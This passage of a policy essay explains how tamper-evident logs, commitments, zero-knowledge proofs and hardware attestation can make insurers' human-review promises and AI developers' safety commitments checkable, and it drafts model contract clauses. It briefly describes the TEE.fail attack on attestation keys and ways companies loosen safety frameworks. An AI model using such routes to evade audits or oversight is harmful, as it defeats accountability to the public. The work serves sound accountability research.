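A tamper-evident log is a record built so that outsiders can detect later changes. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one letter gives a different one. In a hash-chained log, the computer calculates each digest from the new entry and the previous digest, so every digest depends on all the entries before it.

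In a toy version that can be worked out by hand, an insurer logs three reviews that took 12, 9 and 14 minutes. For each entry, it multiplies the previous digest by 31, adds the new review's minutes, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997.

| Minutes | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 × 31 + 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 12 × 31 + 9 | 381 |
| 14 | 381 × 31 + 14 = 11,825 | 858 |

If someone later changes the 9 to a 10, the second digest becomes 382 and the last one becomes 889. Anyone who wrote down 858 at the time can tell that the log has changed, even without having seen the entries.

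This toy example is easy to defeat, because entries of 12, 8 and 45 also end in 858. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has so many possible digests that nobody has publicly shown how to find two files with the same one. Hash functions can become insecure over time, as SHA-1 did. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. An insurer that keeps its logs for decades should take new digests of its old logs whenever a stronger function replaces the one it used.

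### Fixing the date without revealing the contents

The chain alone doesn't stop an insurer from changing an entry and recalculating all the later digests. Somebody else has to hold a digest that the insurer cannot take back. The procedure could work like this:

1. At the end of each day, the insurer publishes the latest digest or sends it to the hospitals it deals with.
2. Months later, a patient claims that nobody reviewed her case.
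3. The insurer gives the log to a court-appointed expert, who recalculates the digests.
4. If her result for that day differs from the published one, the log has changed since then.

Since 1995, a company called Surety has published digests of its customers' documents in the classified section of *The New York Times*. A newspaper works well for this because every reader sees the same digest. If the insurer sent its digests privately, it could keep two versions of the log and give each hospital a different digest. The hospitals would have to compare their digests to detect this.

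Publishing a digest does not reveal the log unless the entries are easy to guess. If an entry contains only a number of minutes, an outsider could calculate the digest for every number from 1 to 60 and see which one matches. The insurer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before calculating the digest, and keeping that number secret until it has to prove what the entry was. Cryptographers call such a digest a commitment. It hides the entry and prevents anyone from passing off a different entry as the original.

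A patient can check her own entry without seeing anyone else's. The insurer combines the digests of individual entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until one digest remains, which it publishes. To prove that her entry is included, the insurer needs to give her only one digest from each round, or 14 digests for 10,000 denials.

These methods would stop a careless deployer from forging its missing files in the week before an inspection. It would have to create any false entries on the day of each decision, before it knew which cases a patient, auditor or court would ask about. If only 20 of 10,000 denials end in a dispute, a deployer that can rewrite its log needs to fake at most 20 reviews. If it has published a digest of the log, it has to fake every review it skips. That is an obstacle if each fake takes effort, but not if a program can produce thousands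 of plausible entries overnight.

### Proving that a program applied the declared rule

Kroll and colleagues extended this idea from records to decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They wanted people to be able to check that an organisation had applied the same rule to everyone, without the organisation having to reveal the rule or anybody's data. They argued that publishing source code is unnecessary, and also not enough, because readers may not understand the code and cannot tell whether the organisation used it to make the decisions.

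Under their proposal, an insurer would first publish a commitment to the rule in its software. For each claim, it would also commit to the patient's data and the decision. It would then publish a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical proof of a statement about hidden information. Here, the statement would be that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the decision the patient received. If the patient suspected that the rule was unlawful, a court could order the insurer to reveal it, and the commitment would prevent the insurer from substituting a better one.

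Zero-knowledge proofs suit a promise such as "we apply the same criteria to every claim". They can't verify "a physician considers every claim", because no program can calculate whether a physician did. They can also require far more computing than the decision itself, especially for a large AI model.

### Apple's published servers

Apple uses a more practical method, called attestation, in Private Cloud Compute, the system it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple promises that these servers use people's data only to answer their requests, keep none of it afterwards and give Apple's staff no access to it. Users can't watch the servers, so Apple lets outsiders check the software.

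Apple publishes each version of the server software and adds its digest to a public tamper-evident log. When a server starts, its hardware computes a digest of the software it is running and signs that digest with a built-in key. The phone checks the signature and looks for the digest in the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can read it. Security researchers can download the published software and look for flaws that might break Apple's promises, and Apple pays them for serious ones.

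An insurer could use attestation for part of its promise. It could publish software that blocks every denial letter until a physician has logged in and opened the hospital's records. Attestation could then show that this software was running when a particular letter went out. The insurer would have to switch software to send letters any earlier, and outsiders would notice the switch.

Researchers have started to adapt the technique to safety tests. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype that runs a test on an AI model inside protected hardware. The developer doesn't have to show the auditor its model, the auditor doesn't have to show the developer the test questions, and outsiders can verify which test produced the result. This would answer much of the objection about secrecy, but only for automated tests.

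Attestation depends on the hardware, which the deployer often owns. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server could steal the signing keys from recent Intel and AMD chips using less than $1,000 of equipment. A dishonest deployer that runs its own servers would already have that access. An outsider may therefore want a third party to run the servers, or at least to inspect them.

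### False from the start

None of these methods can show that an entry was true when somebody made it. A hash-chained log would have preserved the false entries at the Seabrook nuclear plant. If a physician signs a denial after eight seconds and the system records a completed review, the published digest will prove that nobody has changed the record since, but not that the physician reviewed the case.

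An outsider still needs a second record, like Seabrook's door data, to compare with the first. Published digests make such comparisons more reliable. If every evening the insurer publishes a digest of its review log and the hospital publishes a digest of its log of who opened patients' records, neither can later edit its log to match the other's.

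## How should a process commitment be worded?

A process commitment is easiest to enforce if an outsider can tell from a single case whether the deployer broke it. If a health insurer promises that "high-impact decisions receive appropriate human oversight" and then refuses a patient's claim, the patient cannot tell whether the claim was "high-impact", who should have overseen the decision, or what that person had to do. The insurer could settle each question in its own favour after she complains.

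A better promise would name the decisions, the reviewer and the steps, and give the patient a way to check them. It belongs in the insurance policy, where it binds the insurer as a contract. The time limits and sums here are only examples.

### Which decisions, and who reviews them

The term "high-impact" lets the insurer choose which decisions count, much as New York's hiring law lets employers decide whether it covers their software. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar gap in a proposal for government testing of new AI models, which relied on the term "severe risk" without defining it. The clause should depend instead on something the patient can see, such as a letter offering less care than her doctor requested, including a partial approval of five days when the request was for twenty. It should apply whether or not software contributed to the decision. Otherwise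 the insurer could dispute the software's role, as UnitedHealth does when it calls nH Predict a support tool.

The commitment should state what qualifications the reviewer must have. Uber lost its appeal in Amsterdam partly because it had not made clear what its reviewers knew. If the clause required only a medical licence, a dermatologist could reject a request for heart surgery, so it also requires recent experience with the patient's kind of condition.

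California's new privacy rules on automated decisions contain a useful test of human involvement. In the wording that Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, a reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, consider it with any other relevant information, and have "the authority to make or change the decision". Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* reports that the final rules kept this test. But decisions that pass the test fall outside these rules, which gives businesses a reason to claim that their reviewers qualify. So the insurer's clause adds steps that leave a record, such as opening the patient's medical records and writing a reason specific to that patient.

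Giving reviewers authority in writing does little if they would be punished for using it, as they could have been under naviHealth's target of keeping stays within 1% of their projected length. The clause therefore bars targets for how often physicians refuse care or agree with the software.

A deployer that sets a deadline for review should state what happens if the reviewer misses it. Under the proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a developer could release its model if the government's evaluator did not finish in time, so an understaffed evaluator would offer little protection. Under the insurer's clause, by contrast, the insurer pays for the care if no physician has reviewed the request within 14 days, so it gains nothing by leaving difficult requests pending. Urgent requests would need a much shorter limit.

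### Records, exceptions and changes

The insurer's system should record each review automatically, and the insurer should keep the record for longer than a dispute is likely to last. The Dutch fine against Uber in 2026 concerned events as early as 2018, so a policy of deleting logs after 90 days would have left no logs of the earliest events to examine.

A patient should be able to see her own record without suing. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case waited more than two years for a court to order the company to produce its documents. An auditor needs access to all the records. The insurer should not choose the auditor, because of what happened in Gujarat, or decide which employees the auditor can interview, as OpenAI does with Apollo Research.

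Exceptions can undo a promise if few people notice them. Williams and Freund describe one such exception in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The original version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened this to cover a rival that had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a clause about rivals that release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

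An exception does less damage if a named person must approve it beforehand, it expires quickly, and the public learns of it. The insurer's clause allows more time during a computer failure or disaster but never removes the physician's review. Such rules would also have stopped xAI from saying, after it released a model, that its honesty limit did not apply to coding models.

The insurer must be able to change the clause too. California's SB 53 gives an AI company 30 days to publish a material change after making it, but a patient cannot respond to a change she learns about afterwards. The clause gives her 90 days' notice and delays any weakening until her policy renews, so she can choose another insurer. She should also see the old and new wording side by side, because a company's summary may leave things out. For that reason, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warned readers not to rely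 on OpenAI's list of changes.

If a record is missing, the insurer should have to prove that the review took place, since it controls the records.

The last term is the remedy. Brian Dalton, the student who sued over his test score, won only a proper look at his evidence, and the UnitedHealth plaintiffs are struggling to put a price on a review they say never happened. A fixed payment avoids that problem, but it must be large enough that the insurer doesn't save money by skipping reviews. A proper review costs the insurer $40. If it is caught for one in 20 of the reviews it skips, a payment of $500 costs it an average of $25 per skipped review, so skipping still saves money. A payment of $1,000 raises the average to $50. The sum would have to be higher if skipping reviews also let the insurer refuse more care. American courts generally won't enforce a fixed sum far above the likely loss,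 so the insurer should keep a record of how it reached the figure.

### The finished clause

> 1. This clause covers every decision to pay for less care than your doctor requested, including a decision to end care early, whether or not software contributed.
> 2. Before the decision takes effect, a physician must genuinely consider whether you need the care. She must hold a licence in your state and have treated your kind of condition in the past five years.
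> 3. She must at least open your doctor's request and the medical records that came with it, and write a reason that refers to your own circumstances. These steps do not by themselves prove that she genuinely considered your case.
> 4. She may approve the care without anyone's permission. We set no targets for how often physicians refuse care or agree with software, and we do not reward or penalise them for either.
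> 5. If no physician has completed this review within 14 days of the request, we pay for the care. If your care has already begun, we keep paying until she completes the review.
> 6. Our system automatically records who reviewed the request and when, which documents she opened, what any software recommended, and what she decided and why. We publish a daily digest of these records. We keep the records for ten years or until any dispute about them ends, whichever is later.
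> 7. We will give you your own record within ten working days of your request. An auditor appointed by the state insurance regulator may inspect all the records, interview our staff without our approval and publish conclusions.
> 8. During a computer failure or disaster, our chief medical officer may extend the 14-day limit by up to seven days. She must do so in writing beforehand. Within five working days, we publish the reason, the dates and the number of requests affected.
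> 9. We may strengthen this clause at any time. We may weaken it only from your next renewal, after 90 days' notice that shows the old and new wording and our reasons. The auditor decides whether a change weakens it.
> 10. If a record is missing or incomplete, we must prove that the review met this clause.
> 11. If we break paragraphs 2 to 5, we pay for the care until a physician completes a proper review, and we pay you $1,000. You keep your other legal rights. Any patient covered by the policy may enforce this clause.

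The steps in paragraph 3 let a patient prove the simplest breaches from her own record. The phrase "genuinely consider" is deliberately vague so that a court can look at other evidence that a review was only a formality.

Paragraph 11 lets patients enforce the clause because those who get health insurance through an employer, as many Americans do, may not be parties to the contract. Without that paragraph, a court might reject a patient's claim, just as California's highest court rejected an employee's claim against her employer's payroll company.

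### Adding an outcome without promising one

The insurer could follow every paragraph and still refuse care that patients need. A measured result can reveal this without being a promise in itself. The clause might add:

> 12. Each quarter, independent physicians recheck 300 randomly chosen refusals. If they find 12 or more wrong, or if patients win more than half of at least 20 appeals in a year, the auditor investigates and publishes a report within 60 days. We then follow its recommendations or publish our reasons for not doing so. We break this clause if we obstruct the investigation, but not by reaching either threshold.

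A threshold of 12 mistakes limits false alarms while still catching serious problems. If 2% of all refusals are wrong, the physicians will find an average of six mistakes in 300. The chance of finding 12 or more is about 2%, so the insurer would face an unnecessary investigation about once every 13 years. If 6% are wrong, the chance of an investigation rises to about 95% each quarter.

Appeals are a weaker signal than a random recheck. If only 0.2% of patients appeal, as the UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege, an insurer with 10,000 refusals would have just 20 appeals a year, and those cases might not be representative. The insurer could also reduce that number by making it hard to appeal. A random recheck avoids both problems but costs more. Rechecking 300 cases would cost the $36,000 estimated earlier, so four rechecks a year would cost $144,000. A small insurer might do one a year instead.

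An insurer has less to gain from disputing individual mistakes if a bad result leads to an investigation rather than a large penalty. If 12 mistakes triggered a large penalty, the insurer would have a reason to contest every one, and a run of bad luck could put a careful insurer in breach.

### A promise about releasing a model

An AI company might write, "We apply safeguards before deployment to models with dangerous cyber and autonomy capabilities." This could mean models with both capabilities or models with either one, so it is unclear whether the safeguards apply to a model with only cyber capabilities or only autonomy capabilities. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute involved a related question, whether high cyber capability without autonomy was enough to require safeguards.

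| The model has | If it needs both abilities | If cyber capability is enough | If either ability is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both abilities | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Cyber capability only | None | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Autonomy only | None | None | Safeguards |
| Neither ability | None | None | None |

A company can reasonably choose any of these rules, but it should choose before it has a model to release. Nolan reported that The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

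The company must also decide what to do when it isn't sure that a model has an ability. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A clause can settle in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt:

> 1. This commitment applies to a model that has high cyber capability, long-range autonomy or both. Annex 1 defines each capability and names the tests for it.
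> 2. We treat the model as having a capability unless those tests rule it out. If no test can rule it out, this commitment applies.
> 3. The safeguards in Annex 2 must be working before anyone outside the company can use the model, or before more than 50 employees can use it, whichever comes first.
> 4. Before that use begins, our safety committee must approve a written report on the tests and safeguards. It can stop the release or the internal use, and management cannot overrule it.
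> 5. On the day of release, or within 30 days of the start of wider internal use, we publish the test results, the committee's decision and its date. An outside evaluator reads the full report and publishes whether we followed these steps.
> 6. We publish any weakening of this commitment, with our reasons, at least 60 days before it takes effect. The weakening does not apply to a model that we have already begun to test.
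> 7. If the wording has two reasonable meanings, we follow the one that requires more protection until we change it under paragraph 6.
> 8. If we find that we skipped a step, we say so within two days and suspend use of the model until we complete it.

Paragraph 7 is based on a rule in insurance law. American courts often interpret an unclear policy against the insurer that wrote it. No similar rule clearly applies to a published safety framework. The company would also have to make the clause binding, for example by putting it in customers' contracts or in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

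The definitions in the annexes matter as much as the clause, and they can be specific. For example, an August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* sets its cyberattack threshold at a model that can solve, half the time, problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. People could still disagree about which problems to use, but this threshold leaves much less room for disagreement than "dangerous cyber capabilities" would.

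### What two published templates offer

METR wrote its template for companies that must satisfy the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public bodies that buy AI systems. Neither is binding unless someone adopts it. METR says it does not consider its template state of the art or sufficient to make risks acceptable, and the Commission calls its clauses a working document.

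| Term | METR's template | EU model clauses |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The developer's frontier models | The system that an annex describes, including new versions |
| Who can intervene | A board-level committee oversees risk and can raise concerns with the rest of the board | The people overseeing the system must be able to override or stop it |
| Records | Ten years for descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards | The length of the contract, after which the supplier hands over the logs |
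| Outside checks | Independent parties answer set questions about risk at least quarterly, and the report stays private | The buyer can audit once a year or after a substantial change, interview staff and publish its conclusions |
| Changes | The developer publishes material changes within 30 days, with reasons | The supplier must reassess a substantially modified system |
| Failure | The developer plans how to fix it | The supplier gets a reasonable time to fix it and is then in default |

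A drafter could take several terms from the EU clauses. They cover new versions, so a supplier could not escape its obligations by replacing the old one. The supplier must also provide, on request, all the information needed to show that it complied. The buyer normally pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's help with an audit but owes nothing if the audit finds a failure, which gives the supplier a small financial reason to comply even when the buyer does not sue.

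The clauses on human oversight are less complete. They require that people can understand the system, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override it. But the annex for the measures is blank, and the clause that refers to it is optional. A buyer who leaves the annex empty gets something not much firmer than "appropriate human oversight". Sanchez-Graells, in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, likewise criticised an earlier version for leaving most of the substance to future standards or to the parties. He points out in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that a lighter version for lower-risk systems has no default terms on compliance and audits.

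The rights in the EU model clauses also go to the buyer. If a city uses a supplier's software to assess benefit claims, the clauses let the city audit the supplier. They do not give that right to a person who lost her benefits, so the city would have to add it.

METR's template has better rules on redaction. A company that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, keep the full text for five years, and show the removed passages to an independent expert who can comment on whether the redactions were justified. The template also requires the board-level committee and the internal auditors to approve any change to the framework.

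The template's weakest term is the trigger for testing during development. The company tests at "appropriate" points, including at each doubling of effective computing power, after each later phase of training, before giving new teams access, "and/or" when the model shows new abilities. A company could argue that "and/or" lets it test at only one of these points. Requiring tests "at each of the following points" would remove the problem. The template also commits the company to keep track of its key decisions but not to have the documents ready, and outsiders would need those documents to find out why it approved a release.

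### Would companies simply promise less?

Companies may respond to enforcement by promising less, as OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have done in the separate documents they wrote for legal compliance. In its document, for example, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts.

Some of the dropped promises were weaker than they looked. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would keep its commitment to pause, and they argue that it was right to drop the commitment if it was not going to keep it. But they also think dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have hurt its reputation. Even a promise that nobody can enforce in court may therefore have some value.

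A company can publish both goals and binding commitments if it labels them clearly. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and says they are not hard commitments. It could pair them with a few inexpensive binding steps. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval before the company releases a model above a certain capability, or setting a minimum level of staff or investment for safety work. An outsider could check either more easily than whether risks were "acceptable".

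Wording alone cannot make a company promise anything. A hospital that buys software can refuse to sign without the clause, but the public has no such power over a developer's voluntary framework. For voluntary promises, the objection is mostly correct unless a law sets a minimum. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices when competition increased.

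### What if the steps go out of date?

Anthropic gave this as a reason to stop specifying safeguards for much more advanced models, an approach it called "overly rigid". A rule that physicians spend ten minutes on each file could also go out of date once software assembles the records for them.

The clauses above put the parts most likely to change, such as the names of tests, in annexes. The terms about who decides, who can stop the decision and who can see the record depend much less on technology. A company can also schedule its tests by progress instead of by date. METR's template, for example, requires a test each time computing power doubles.

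Notice periods are more of a problem for developers. A company that releases a model every month and must wait 60 days to change a test might have to use an outdated test on two more models. It could add a stronger test immediately, because the clause delays only changes that weaken testing. If it wants to replace a test, the outside evaluator could approve the change early after confirming that the new test is at least as demanding. The company would then depend on the evaluator's speed, but a short delay is better than letting the company decide for itself that an inconvenient test is out of date.

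### Do good records punish honest deployers?

An insurer that records an eight-second review creates evidence against itself and may be easier to sue than one that keeps no log, which seems to reward the less honest company. Critics similarly used OpenAI's own system card against it.

The missing-record rule removes much of this advantage, because an insurer that promised to keep a log but has no record of a review must prove in some other way that the review took place. The fixed payment keeps occasional mistakes affordable. If a careful insurer misses 20 reviews out of 10,000 and every affected patient finds out, it pays $20,000, or 5% of the $400,000 it spends on reviews each year. An insurer that skipped 2,000 reviews would owe $2 million. Both insurers would also have to pay for care while the patients waited for a proper review.

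The insurer could avoid the $1,000 payment by finding the gap and giving the patient a proper review before she complains. Halving the payment would not be enough to encourage reporting. If the insurer had only a one-in-20 chance of getting caught, it would pay an average of $50 for hiding the breach and $500 for reporting it. Even with a full waiver, an insurer might hide a breach if the new review was likely to approve expensive care, so the auditor would still have to look for unreported gaps.

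The clause doesn't protect an insurer from a rival that makes no promise and keeps no records. If an insurer keeps a log, patients could use it against that insurer in a negligence lawsuit as well as a contract case. If all insurers had a legal duty to keep the same records, none would be at a disadvantage for keeping them.

### Staff who serve the record

Physicians may start to care more about completing the record than about the patient. If the log takes two minutes of each ten-minute review, logging 10,000 reviews a year would take physicians 333 hours and cost about $80,000. An automatic log would avoid most of this cost, but physicians would still have to write their reasons, and they could paste the same reason into hundreds of files. An auditor can search for repeated wording, but some repetition is innocent because many patients have similar conditions.

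The insurer can test whether a step is worth the time by planting known errors in the queue, as it might to detect a nominal review. Suppose half of its physicians, chosen at random, write a full reason for each planted refusal and the other half only sign. If both groups catch the same share of the errors, writing reasons does not improve the reviews. The patient may still need the reason for her appeal, but the insurer could shorten it and give physicians more time with the medical records.
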